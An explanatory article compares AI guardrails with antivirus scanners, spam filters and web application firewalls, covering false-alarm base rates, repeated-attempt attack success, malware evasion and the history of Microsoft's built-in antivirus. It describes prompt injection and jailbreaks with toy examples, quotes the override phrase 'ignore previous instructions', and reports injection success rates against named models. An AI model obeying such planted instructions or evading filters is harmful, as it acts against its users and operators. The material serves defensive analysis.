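# Antivirus, spam filtering and web application firewalls as precedents for AI guardrails

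## AI guardrails and the three security products they resemble

An AI guardrail is a filter that inspects what goes into or comes out of an AI model and blocks or flags whatever looks like an attack or a breach of policy. It is usually a classifier, a smaller model trained on labelled examples to sort text into safe and unsafe. Companies put guardrails around chatbots and agents (AI models that use tools such as email, files or payments to carry out a task). Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes guardrails as a layer between the user and the model, and distinguishes them from alignment, which trains the model itself to refuse. A company can add or replace a guardrail without changing the model. Antivirus scanners, spam filters and web application firewalls appealed to buyers for the same reason, because they could be added in front of software that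 the buyers could not easily fix.

A guardrail can work at several points. It can check the user's input before it reaches the model. Many systems also fetch documents or call tools, and a guardrail can check the resulting web page, email or database record before the model reads it. It can also check the model's answer, for instance to catch a leaked phone number. The software company Red Hat adds a runtime stage, where rules check each tool call the model proposes. Many of these runtime controls are ordinary permissions, such as a list of allowed tools, and they work even when nothing has detected an attack.

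An input filter misses instructions that reach the model only later, through a tool call, according to Orca Security's comparison of guardrail types, which gives Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Google's Model Armor as examples of input filters. An output filter lets through a wrong answer that breaks no content rule.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to swear, and a user asks for a bedtime story about a parrot that repeats everything it heard on a pirate ship. If the model includes swear words in the story, the user has jailbroken it.

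A prompt injection is text that makes a model act against the intent of its user or operator. Often a third party plants it in a web page, an email or a file. Suppose a recipe site includes a hidden line, in white text on a white background, telling any AI that reads the page to finish with a poem about turnips. Someone who asks an assistant for the shopping list also gets the poem. Prompt injection becomes serious with agents because they can take actions. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) gives an example in which an agent mistakes an email for orders from its owner and carries out an action that nobody wanted.

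People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained. His definitions, reposted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, separate the two by how the application works. Prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted instructions. Jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside the model. The name "prompt injection" echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. But language models enforce no security boundary inside the prompt, a difference that David C stresses in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

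Whether an attack is a jailbreak or an injection determines who the filter's adversary is. A jailbreaker is the user, who sees every reply and can try again immediately. Someone who plants an injection may have to write the text once and wait for a victim's agent to read it, although they can test it on their own account first.

The classifier has the same weakness in both cases. Blue41, a security group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, explains that it searches for linguistic clues and blocks text that resembles known attacks. This catches blunt phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" but misses an injection that reads like an ordinary comment and does harm only in the application it targets.

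### Antivirus, spam filters and web application firewalls

Antivirus software inspects files on a computer and, in later versions, the behaviour of running programs. Its classic method is to search new input for signatures, which are stored patterns taken from known attacks. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains that signatures catch known attacks promptly but have trouble with unknown ones and need frequent updates. The paper is about intrusion detection systems, a related product that watches a computer's logs for break-ins. The attackers antivirus software faces are malware writers, mostly after money, who can install the same product and test a file against it before release. Households and companies typically pay a yearly subscription for each machine.

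A spam filter inspects the sending server, headers, links and wording of each incoming message. Its opponents are bulk senders, who can profit even if almost nobody replies, and fraudsters who want passwords or payments. The mail provider usually pays for filtering as part of running the mailbox, though many companies buy an extra filter for their staff. Filters can also block legitimate messages, and a job offer in the junk folder may do more harm than ten advertisements in the inbox.

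A web application firewall, or WAF, sits in front of a website and inspects the requests that browsers and programs send to it. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) describes how a WAF checks headers, the structure of the request and the signatures of known attacks such as SQL injection. The site's operator pays for the firewall. Anyone who can reach the site can attack it, and many attackers use automated scanners. Of the three products, the WAF most closely resembles a guardrail, because hostile requests arrive by the same route as customers' requests, which the operator has to let through.

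### Rare attacks and repeated attempts

Two rates describe any of these filters. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Neither rate gives the share of alarms that are real, because that share also depends on how common attacks are. If *π* is the proportion of attacks in the traffic, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate, then

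$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose a filter with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% screens 1,000,000 items, of which 100 are attacks. It flags 90 of the attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless items. Fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,089 alarms are real.

Better detection hardly helps, because a filter that caught all 100 attacks would still raise 9,999 false alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 8%, and the rate would have to fall to about 9 in 100,000 for half of them to be real. Axelsson got a similar result for a small computer installation that he assumed writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms are real. At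 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and he expected that nobody would react to an alarm at that rate.

Tests of guardrails tend to hide this because their builders include plenty of attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read an agent's record of actions, and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They calculated that if 2% of sessions were under attack, one of their own detectors would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, made the same calculation for a filter that reads prompts, and found that 89% of its alarms are real when one prompt in ten is an injection, but only 7% are when one in a thousand is.

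The harm a false alarm does depends on whether an analyst reviews it or the filter blocks automatically. In the worked example, an analyst who reads every alarm reads about 112 for each attack found. With automatic blocking, the filter stops 1% of honest use, which can already be too much. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard, a popular detector, caught 22.8% of injections at its default setting and wrongly blocked 3% of harmless use. The researchers doubted that any model provider would want a detector with that false-positive rate. The problem is worse for agents because a filter may have to screen every tool output, and *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) points out that harmless outputs far outnumber injected ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a task with twenty tool calls has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

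Repetition also helps attackers, so a filter that stops 95% of attacks can still be weak against a patient attacker. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who tries fifty times has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, and published figures show how wrong it can be to assume they are. These figures measure how often an attack succeeds against an AI model, in some cases with extra safeguards around it, rather than how often a separate filter misses the attack, but the same calculation applies to repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes later ones for several models, and VentureBeat covers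 a test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. The last column below gives the success rate we would expect from the single-attempt rate if attempts were independent.

| Model and source | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
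| GPT 5.6 Sol (Schneier) | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Schneier) | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |

Every measured figure is below the prediction. One likely reason is that some scenarios are easier to attack than others. An average success rate of 5% could mean that attacks always work in one scenario out of twenty and never work in the rest, in which case fifty attempts would achieve no more than one attempt. Real differences are less extreme, but any variation keeps the success rate over many attempts below the prediction, because the easy scenarios are broken early and the hard ones remain. Another likely reason is that attempts resemble each other. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so resending it gains nothing, and rewording it slightly may gain little.

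But an attacker who sees what failed can change it, so the fiftieth attempt may be far better than the first. The defender can also learn, and may close the account after the tenth. The 92% is therefore only a reference point, and it depends heavily on the single-attempt success rate. At 0.2%, at least one of fifty independent attempts succeeds about 10% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites an Anthropic test in which no attack on the model's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios.

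### Who has made the comparison, and to what end

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* argues against relying on guardrails by comparing them to WAFs. Red Hat says a WAF can cover holes in an application that nobody can properly harden, but is "at best a safety net" for known attacks and no substitute for a secure application. It would rather see effort go into teaching models which instructions outrank others, keeping instructions and data apart, and limiting the damage a hijacked agent can do.

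It also gives a reason why guardrails may fare badly. A filter has to be quick, so it runs on a weaker model than the one it protects, and an attacker can hide an injection in a puzzle or role-play that only the stronger model can work out. An equally strong filter would make every request slower and more expensive. The argument applies most strongly to filters that read input, because an output filter may see the puzzle already solved.

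Vendrell Farreny and colleagues, of the security vendor NeuralTrust, draw the opposite lesson from the WAF. It became a standard layer because network firewalls could not detect attacks inside valid web requests. They argue that AI applications now need their own firewall because WAFs cannot detect attacks written in ordinary language. They acknowledge that the comparison has limits, since a WAF checks each request separately, while an attacker in a conversation can spread the attack over several messages that each look harmless.

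*To See AI Security's Future, Look to Network Security's Past* (Truesdell, 2025), written for the vendor Pangea, starts from intrusion detection. Attackers once split a hostile payload across several network packets, so detection products began reassembling the packets before inspecting them. Truesdell expects attackers to split an injection between a user's message and a retrieved document, and recommends reassembling the pieces before inspection here too. Truesdell therefore treats evasion as an engineering problem of a kind the industry has solved before.

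Zenity Labs' *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI* is much less hopeful. It calls guardrails soft boundaries, which work most of the time, and contrasts them with hard boundaries in software, which make a forbidden action impossible unless there is a bug. A statistical filter will always misjudge some input, so an attacker can get past a soft boundary without finding a bug.

Each author draws a lesson consistent with what that author sells or recommends, and all of them argue from analogy rather than from records of how the older products performed. The comparison can be tested against those records if it is split into separate patterns. These patterns need not occur together, since a product can be easy to evade and still be worth having, or sell well for reasons unrelated to how much it catches.

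1. Detection stops improving. The detection rate climbs for some years and then levels off at whatever false-positive rate users will tolerate. That condition matters, since any filter can catch more attacks by flagging more of everything.

2. Evasion never ends. However often the vendor updates the filter, attackers find versions that pass. A static test, which uses a fixed collection of attacks that nobody wrote with the product in mind, can miss this entirely. An adaptive attack, which the attacker keeps revising against the particular defence until it succeeds or the attacker gives up, is the harder trial.

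3. Customers make compliance purchases: they buy mainly because a rule, an auditor, an insurer or a customer contract asks for the product. Such a buyer needs a filter that is present and documented, and has little reason to pay more for one that catches more. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues already include a table that matches their proposed firewall to the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency.

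4. Platform owners and large vendors absorb the market. A platform owner is the company that controls the system under protection, such as Microsoft for Windows or an AI developer for its model. It can build in a filter of its own, while large security companies buy the independent makers. Zenity Labs already describes guardrails as a commodity that customers can get from their AI provider, from open-source projects or from a commercial vendor.

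## Antivirus scanners and the malware written to evade them

Antivirus scanners began with a method that a person could carry out by hand. An antivirus company obtains a sample of a malicious program, perhaps from a customer's infected computer. An analyst takes the program apart and looks for a signature, a run of bytes that every copy contains and other software is unlikely to contain. The company then searches a large collection of harmless files for the same bytes, because a signature that also matched part of Windows could disable customers' computers all at once. If no harmless file matches, the company sends the signature to customers' scanners in an update. The journalist Brian Krebs recalled on Krebs on Security (2014) that around 1999 most antivirus firms had only a couple of people in a laboratory doing this work.

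Fred Cohen, the computer scientist who first formally defined a computer virus, described a minimal scanner in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). He imagined a virus that always puts 1234567 on the first line of an infected file, and a replacement for the computer's "run" command that refuses to start any file with that first line. An attacker who knows about the scanner can evade it by changing the line to 123456.

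Signature scanning leaves a gap even when nobody is trying to evade it. *Testing of "Dynamic Detection"* (Morgenstern and Marx, 2007) points out that customers have no protection against a new program until its signature arrives. *CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008) measured the gap for McAfee by running a year's archive of its signature files, one per week, over 7,220 malware samples collected over a year. McAfee's updates eventually caught 5,147 of the samples, on average about 48 days after the collectors first saw them. That average excludes anything McAfee never caught. Obscure malware could go undetected for weeks, but companies could respond much faster when a new program was spreading widely. A January 2008 test gave its top mark to companies that usually responded to an outbreak within two hours, according to Eckelberry's *Latest antivirus test results from Andreas Marx*.

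### Cohen's proof

Cohen also proved that no program can identify every virus without error, a result that reached a wide readership with Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*. A virus, in Cohen's sense, is a program that alters other programs so that they include a copy of it, possibly a modified one. Suppose that someone has written a perfect detector, *D*. Given any program at all, *D* eventually stops and answers correctly whether the program is a virus. An attacker can then build *D* into a new program, *CV* (for "contradictory virus"), which works as follows:

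1. *CV* runs *D* on *CV* itself.
2. If *D* answers "virus", *CV* exits and infects nothing.
3. If *D* answers "not a virus", *CV* infects another program.

If *D* classifies *CV* as a virus, *CV* never infects anything, so it is not a virus and *D* is wrong. If *D* classifies *CV* as harmless, *CV* infects other programs and *D* is wrong again. Because *D* is wrong either way, a perfect detector cannot exist.

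This result does not limit the share of real viruses that a scanner can catch, since a scanner could be right about every program that anyone has actually written and still fail on *CV*. A detector that misses nothing is also possible, provided that users accept false alarms. For example, a computer can run only approved programs, though this blocks much harmless software. Cohen recognised this option and suggested flagging behaviour that is rare in normal use, with a threshold for raising an alarm, but an attacker who learns the threshold can stay below it.

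Cohen wrote that every virus can be detected by some scanner, but no scanner can detect every virus. The proof does not settle how well antivirus works, because that depends on how quickly scanner developers and virus writers can respond to each other, and at what cost.

### Moves and countermoves

A signature relies on bytes that stay the same from copy to copy, so virus writers began removing them. An encrypted virus scrambles its body with a different key for each copy and begins with a short routine that unscrambles it. Only that routine stays the same, so scanners searched for it. A polymorphic virus changes the routine too, for instance by adding instructions that have no effect. Cohen had sketched a similar virus in 1984, which inserts random statements into each copy of itself. He had also used another self-contradicting program to show that no detector can always tell whether two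 programs are equivalent versions of one virus.

Antivirus companies responded with emulation. The scanner runs the start of a suspect program inside a simulated computer, where it can do no damage, and waits for the program to unscramble itself. Then it searches the simulated memory for an ordinary signature. Emulation is slow, so the scanner has to stop at some point, and malware can delay unscrambling itself until then. Polymorphic viruses kept causing problems for years. In December 2007, fewer than half of the products entered in VB100, a trade magazine's certification test, passed. Virus Bulletin (2007) attributed the failures mainly to polymorphic viruses and false positives.

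Heuristics are rules for flagging files by suspicious traits instead of exact bytes. Many early viruses attached themselves to the end of a program and made it jump there as soon as it started. Legitimate software of the time did not do this, so a scanner could treat the jump as a warning sign even in a file that no analyst had seen. Vendors such as Cylance later trained machine-learning models to sort files by such traits.

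Malware writers also used packers, which compress or encrypt a whole program and add a routine that restores it when it runs. A scanner cannot block every packed program, because software companies pack their products to protect them from copying. Bartosz Wójcik, who develops a tool of this kind, complained in a comment under the Krebs on Security post that false alarms had lost the business many customers.

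By 2014 criminals could buy packing as a service, a commercial form of adaptive attack. According to Krebs, a "crypting" service scanned a customer's malware with all the antivirus products on the market, encrypted the file so that it looked different, and scanned it again, repeating this until no product detected it. Some services automated the whole job with a program that collected the malware from the customer's server, replaced it with a version that no scanner recognised, and messaged the customer when it was ready.

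Testing malware against antivirus scanners was already cheap in 2007. The Register's *Anti-virus protection gets worse* (2007) cites Kaspersky antivirus researchers who found malware writers using public websites such as VirusTotal, which ran any uploaded file through 32 products. Other sites, such as AvCheck.ru, charged up to a dollar per scan and promised not to share the file with antivirus companies.

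### Why hand-made signatures stopped scaling

AV-TEST, a German testing laboratory, had 28,613 different malware samples on record in 1994. Its head, Andreas Marx, gave later figures in Virus Bulletin's *Malware vs. Anti-Malware* (2008). The laboratory received about 333,000 samples in 2005, 972,000 in 2006 and 5,490,000 in 2007, which is about 15,000 a day for 2007. If one analyst could handle twenty a day, a company would have needed about 750 analysts to keep up.

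These figures count files, and there were far fewer distinct malicious programs. AV-TEST told samples apart by checksum, a number computed from a file's contents that changes if even one byte does. If a criminal repacked one program a thousand times, AV-TEST counted a thousand samples. But the inflated count is a fair measure of the work facing a company that made its signatures by hand, since each repacked file might need a new signature.

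The companies did ship more updates. AV-TEST, which tracked 45 products, downloaded 111,566 in 2005 and 148,869 in 2007, an increase of a third, and their total size tripled. Over the same period, the number of malware samples grew sixteenfold. Marx attributed longer scans, heavier memory use and more false positives to ever larger signature databases, and expected the industry to need a different technology sooner or later. According to Krebs, the leading firms had already bought other companies to automate the detection and sorting of new malware.

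Cloud lookup shortened the wait for updates. McAfee's version, Artemis, sends a short fingerprint of a suspicious file to the company's servers, which check it against current information. AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Virus Comparative* (2009) described the protection as almost instantaneous for the most common malware. The company still has to recognise the file as malicious, but it no longer has to deliver a signature to every customer first. Cloud lookup also keeps some of the detection rules on the company's servers, where attackers cannot examine them directly, although they can still submit files and see which ones are detected. However, a simple fingerprint fails on a file that differs by one byte, and the scanner needs a connection. In AV-Comparatives' March 2026 *Malware Protection Test*, Panda's product detected 88.2% of samples online and only 56.1% offline.

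Behaviour monitoring watches a program as it runs and intervenes if, say, it starts encrypting all of a user's documents. Repacking helps an attacker much less here, because the unpacked program still has to do the same harmful things. But the malware is already running by the time the monitor detects it. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective/Proactive Test August 2010* (2010) found that in several cases behaviour blockers warned about some of the malware's changes without protecting the computer. Marx complained that some products showed users warnings they could not understand and left them to decide what to do.

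### How laboratories chose their samples, and who paid

Buyers can hardly test antivirus products themselves, so they rely on laboratories, whose choice of samples strongly affects the scores. In the 2000s many tests used the WildList, a shared list of malware that contributors had seen on real computers. To pass the best known of these tests, VB100, a product had to detect every sample and raise no false alarms. iTnews' *Latest VB100 malware test brings good news* describes a round with 100 samples in which all but two vendors passed.

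AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, had a low opinion of the WildList. Its *Fee structure* describes a 2007 workshop in Reykjavik where most of the vendors' technical staff admitted they liked WildList tests because they were easy to pass and good for marketing. The list still included boot-sector viruses, which had spread on floppy disks ten years earlier.

Larger collections also had problems. AV-TEST's *Test Strategies and Common Mistakes* (2007) warned that many products recognised files by their exact checksums. A vendor that had obtained the same files could therefore score very well and still miss a slightly altered copy. One remedy is the retrospective test, in which the laboratory stops updating a product on a certain date and tries it on malware that appeared later. This measures the heuristics alone, but it can underrate a product that normally queries a cloud service. AV-Comparatives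 now also runs a "real-world" test that uses malware from live web addresses, with every layer of the product active. Its *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) covered 20 products and checked whether each threat altered the computer.

The better tests also count false alarms on harmless files. AV-TEST used 65,000 harmless files in January 2008. AV-Comparatives lowers a product's award for false alarms. F-Secure and TotalAV protected best in March 2026 but missed the top award because each had raised 19 false alarms.

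Vendors provide much of the money for antivirus testing. AV-Comparatives began charging them in 2008. It says the fee pays for services such as bug reports, lists of missed samples and the right to use its logo in advertising, and has no influence on the results. It also says that all the major testers charge for their services. AV-TEST's list of publications, *International Presence and Publications*, includes reports marked as commissioned by Bitdefender and other vendors. Daniel Schrader, a former employee of Symantec and Trend Micro, wrote in a comment under Krebs's post that vendors paid for most of the testing, and reported having helped to manage some of it and knowing how they "stack the deck".

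None of this shows that a laboratory falsified a score. More subtly, vendors build what the laboratories measure. Marx wrote that developers often got a budget only if they could show that their work would improve the product's test results.

### Whether detection stagnated

By 2007, the best scanners detected nearly all the malware that vendors already had. AV-TEST ran 29 products on 874,822 samples that August, and the best detected 99.88%, as Virus Bulletin's *AVK tops latest AV-Test charts* (2007) reports. Five months later, the top product detected 1,022,418 of 1,024,381 samples, according to Patrizio's *Antivirus bake-off* (2008). AV-TEST itself regarded differences such as 99.5% against 99.7% as meaningless in many cases. The products tested were also the stronger ones on the market. AV-Comparatives (2007) admitted only products that detected at least 85% of its collection, and it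 mentioned little-known ones that did not reach 20%. Scores on known samples gave buyers little indication of how well a product would detect new malware.

Malware newer than a scanner's last update is a much harder test. *Retrospective Testing* (Marx, 2002) reports how scanners three and six months out of date handled later malware. At the time, some marketing departments were claiming that heuristics could catch 95% of new viruses. The figures are averages across products.

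| Type of new malware | Scanner three months old | Scanner six months old |
|---|---|---|
| Macro viruses (in office documents) | 86% | 75% |
| Script viruses | 58% | 43% |
| Windows file viruses | 57% | 37% |
| Windows worms, backdoors and Trojan horses | 19% | 12% |

The last row covers programs that spread over networks, give an attacker remote access or pose as something useful. Programmers usually wrote them in high-level languages, and Marx explained that a scanner would have taken too long to examine such complex files thoroughly.

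Five years later, results on new malware were getting worse. The German computer magazine *c't* tried 17 products on completely new samples at the end of 2007. According to the summary quoted in Slashdot's *Anti-Virus Effectiveness Down from Last Year*, their heuristics typically recognised 20–30%, down from 40–50% in the magazine's previous test, published at the start of the year. The best product, ESET's NOD32, recognised 68%. The two tests used different malware, so the scanners may not have deteriorated. Malware writers may have become better at testing their code against them, as the Kaspersky researchers believed.

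*c't* also made its own variants of known viruses, and practically every scanner missed at least some of them. The forum thread *Antivirus protection worse than a year ago* (Malcontent, 2007) shows that this annoyed people in the industry. Some participants argued that the good side should never create viruses and that retrospective tests were the proper method. Others replied that criminals make variants all the time. The objection is ethical and does not affect the figures for malware that *c't* did not make.

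Oberheide and colleagues examined the same period in more detail. They collected 7,220 samples, updated ten antivirus engines the day after collection ended, and compared detection by the age of the sample. Because the engines were up to date, this was an easier test than *c't*'s. The table gives the average for one engine and the result for all ten together.

| Age of the malware | One engine | Ten engines combined |
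|---|---|---|
| Up to three months | 73.9% | 96.7% |
| Up to one month | 63.1% | 95.0% |
| Up to one week | 59.6% | 94.4% |
| One day | 52% | 88% |

Individual products detected from about 40% to almost 80% of malware less than a week old. The second column shows that they often missed different samples, so an attacker who had evaded one had not necessarily evaded the others. In a trial on university computers, a program posing as a serial-number generator for the game *Warcraft 3* got past the installed McAfee scanner, but several other engines flagged it. However, a system that blocks whatever any of its ten engines flags also produces the false alarms of all ten. Crypting services, which check a file against every product, are also built to defeat such a combination.

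These studies mostly measured whether a scanner recognised a file before it ran. Later tests allowed products to use all their layers of protection, and the scores are much higher. AV-TEST tested 25 home and eight corporate products in November and December 2012, and on average they blocked 92% of "zero-day" attacks, meaning attacks that were new to the vendors. The Register's *Today's antivirus apps ARE 'worse at slaying hidden threats'* (2013) presented this as a decline. By 2026 the best business products were stopping 399 of 400 real-world cases (99.8%), according to AV-Comparatives results reported in J-Stories' *Independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up*.

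In AV-Comparatives' test of March 2026, antivirus products stopped most of the malware that their scanners missed. The test used 10,000 recent samples and 20 consumer products at their default settings. On average, the products recognised 91.2% of the samples offline and 96.8% online. The laboratory then ran the samples each product had missed, and average protection rose to 99.79%. Of the roughly 320 samples that got past the average product's scan, only 21 infected the computer. Panda's scanner missed about 1,180, but the product still stopped all but 83 of them. Microsoft Defender, which comes with Windows, let seven samples through.

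Several features of the test inflate these scores or make them harder to interpret. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples in early February and tested in early March, which gave vendors about a month to learn of each sample. Half of the 20 products use engines from just three companies, so the average counts some engines several times. However, the laboratory dropped some older samples that every product had detected, which lowered the scores slightly. The results also cannot be compared with those of the 2007 tests, which used older malware and, at AV-Comparatives, the best possible settings instead of the defaults.

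Even so, it seems that recognising new files by their appearance ran into trouble around 2007, and that the product as a whole kept improving because vendors added cloud lookup and behaviour monitoring. Both gave the defender information that the file's bytes alone did not contain.

Attacks aimed at a single victim are the hardest to measure. An attacker can prepare malware for the one product the victim uses and send it only once. Laboratories collect malware that somebody has already found, so their tests cannot include a file that nobody has noticed. An intruder may also use no malware at some stages. During the Michigan trial, several engines flagged PsExec, a legitimate tool for controlling other computers remotely. The researchers dismissed the alarm only after checking who was running it and what else had happened on the machine.

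AV-Comparatives' "endpoint prevention and response" test comes closer to this kind of attack because it stages whole intrusions instead of running single files. According to the press release *Toughest Test Yet* (2026), 11 of 14 products passed in September 2026. A pass means that a product met the laboratory's standard against its own staged attacks, and doesn't show how often the product would detect attackers who prepare for one particular company.

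### "Antivirus is dead"

Symantec made Norton, one of the best-known antivirus products. In May 2014 Brian Dye, a senior vice president at the company, told *The Wall Street Journal* that antivirus "is dead". He also estimated that antivirus caught about 45% of attacks, and people have cited that figure ever since as if it were a test result.

The executive's 45% estimate came without a sample set, a list of products or a definition of an attack, so it cannot be compared with AV-TEST's 92% from little more than a year before. News reports also differed on what it described. Hackett (2014), in *No, anti-virus software isn't dead (yet)*, writes that "traditional cybersecurity methods" catch "more than 45 percent" of threats. Rolfes (2014), in *R.I.P. traditional anti-virus software*, writes that antivirus programs in general let through about 55% of attacks, while ITPro's *Symantec* applies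 the 55% to Symantec's own software.

Dye was also talking about money, and said in the same interview that Symantec did not think of antivirus as "a moneymaker in any way", although it still brought in about 40% of the company's revenue. Symantec was about to sell new services that looked for intruders who had already got in, a market that the research firm Gartner expected to grow enormously. Dye soon told Hackett the point had been that antivirus alone was not enough. The Dutch malware-detection firm RedSocks, which also had a commercial interest, reported in the same week that antivirus had missed more than a quarter of malicious files in the first three months of 2014.

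Krebs agreed with much of the criticism. Because of crypting services, someone who opened an infected attachment within 12 to 24 hours of a criminal mailing would very likely get no warning. But he thought antivirus still had some use, because scanners often recognise a new variant by its resemblance to an old one, and some criminals use a bad crypting service or none. Schneier endorsed this view in *Is Antivirus Dead?* (2014), writing that antivirus would not stop malware designed to get past it but would stop the random, unsophisticated attacks he called the "background radiation" of the internet.

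The test results fit this reply fairly well. Products stop nearly all malware that circulates widely enough for laboratories to collect it, and a user who switched off the scanner would be exposed to all of it again. However, the strength of the argument depends on how many attackers remain unsophisticated. Checking a file against the scanners before release was never expensive, at a dollar a scan, so antivirus raised the cost of an attack without making it prohibitive.

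A scanner can also be useful after it has missed malware. Oberheide and colleagues kept a copy of every program that the university computers ran, so that they could rescan the copies whenever new signatures arrived and identify machines infected weeks earlier. An administrator can then clean those machines. The operator of an AI guardrail can rescan old conversations in the same way, but rescanning will not recall an email that a hijacked agent has already sent.

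## Microsoft's built-in antivirus and the merger of the vendors

Antivirus companies made most of their money from protecting Windows computers, so they depended on Microsoft for access to the operating system. In 2006 Microsoft began competing with them by selling its own security service, Windows Live OneCare, while still controlling what their products could do on Windows.

### The dispute over Vista

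Symantec complained unofficially to the European Commission about Microsoft's plan to bundle security software with Vista, then the next version of Windows, according to InternetNews' *Symantec Is On Guard*. By September 2006 the argument was mainly about two features, and the Mail & Guardian's *Antivirus vendors raise threats over Vista in Europe* (2006) gives both sides. Symantec denied having complained formally and said it was only answering the Commission's questions.

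One feature was the Windows Security Center, which warned users when a PC had no working firewall or antivirus. Symantec's Norton 2007 switched it off in Windows XP so that customers saw only Symantec's console. Symantec wanted to do the same in Vista, arguing that two consoles would confuse people. Ben Fathi of Microsoft replied that some larger vendors did not want users to see the Security Center's links to rival products, and that smaller vendors were glad of the free marketing.

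The other feature was PatchGuard, which stops software from altering the kernel, the core of the operating system, in 64-bit versions of Windows. Some security products had altered the kernel to monitor other programs' requests to the system. Behaviour monitoring relied on this, so PatchGuard threatened the method that vendors were adopting as signatures failed. The Commission seemed to want a way to turn PatchGuard off. Fathi refused because virus writers would use it first, and because Windows cannot tell whether code in the kernel is malicious.

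Both objections to PatchGuard and both defences of it had some merit, and the industry was divided. The British vendor Sophos was content with both features. McAfee sided with Symantec and took out a full-page advertisement in the *Financial Times*, as Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006) reports.

Microsoft gave way in part on 13 October 2006, after the Commission advised it to make changes. Microsoft's *Brad Smith Press Conference Transcript* (2006) describes the changes. A rival console could now notify the Security Center that it would send a particular warning itself. The Security Center would then stop sending that warning, and would resume if the user removed the rival product. Microsoft kept PatchGuard but promised new interfaces that would give security products the information they needed from the kernel. It also placed a link to other vendors' products beside the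 link to its own on Vista's welcome screen.

Analysts quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Opening Up Vista Kernel To Security Vendors* did not expect the kernel interfaces until Vista's first service pack, 12 to 18 months after Vista's release. Symantec complained that it had not seen the technical details. Microsoft published a first draft of the interfaces that December (Cherry, 2007, *Draft Kernel Patch Protection API Published*). Gartner analyst John Pescatore thought the compromises acceptable but noted that Microsoft had acted only after the EU spoke up.

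### From a paid service to part of Windows

Microsoft struggled to sell antivirus software even though it owned Windows. Its product, OneCare, won only 2% of the market in two years, according to *Microsoft Kills OneCare, Offers Morro as Free Replacement* (Linsenbach). In November 2008 Microsoft announced that it would stop selling OneCare the following June and give consumers a simpler product for free (Microsoft, 2008). Symantec called this "a capitulation" (Leffall, 2008, *Free 'Morro' Antivirus To Replace Microsoft OneCare*).

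The free product, Security Essentials, came out on 29 September 2009. Prince's *Microsoft Security Essentials Available Sept. 29* (2009) reports that it left out OneCare's firewall and backup tools. Directions on Microsoft's *Security Essentials Provides Free Antimalware* (2009) adds that it was for home use only and required a genuine copy of Windows. People still had to choose to install it, and many installed nothing. Microsoft's *Protecting you from malware* reports that at least 24% of Windows 7 PCs had no up-to-date protection and tended to stay that way for a long time.

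Windows 8 came with antivirus in 2012, under the name Windows Defender. It stayed dormant while another product was active and up to date. A McAfee manager quoted in OnMSFT's *Windows 8 antivirus feature will stay dormant* (2012) believed that Microsoft had let the vendors keep their customers mostly because of pressure from PC makers. Antivirus companies paid the PC makers to install trial versions on new machines, as a researcher at the vendor ESET explained in Softpedia's *Some Computer Manufacturers May Disable Windows 8’s Windows Defender*. At first, then, Defender mainly protected PCs that came without a trial or whose owners had let one lapse.

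Early versions of Defender were weak. Bitdefender's *15 Percent of Most Common Malware Threats Bypass Windows Defender* (2012) describes a test in which 61 of 385 common malware samples infected a Windows 8 PC with Defender running. Bitdefender ran the test and sold a competing product, but others also rated Defender poorly. A freelance reviewer told the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, that Defender was among the worst products until Windows 10.

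The reviewer's explanation for the later improvement appears in the CMA's *NortonLifeLock / Avast provisional findings report* (2022). Since Windows 8, and especially since Windows 10, people who install Windows have agreed to send data to Microsoft. This gives Microsoft many examples of malware, from which it can improve detection, and of legitimate software, from which it can reduce false alarms. Any vendor with many users can learn in this way, but Microsoft gets its users by default. (An AI developer that screens the traffic to its own model has a similar advantage.)

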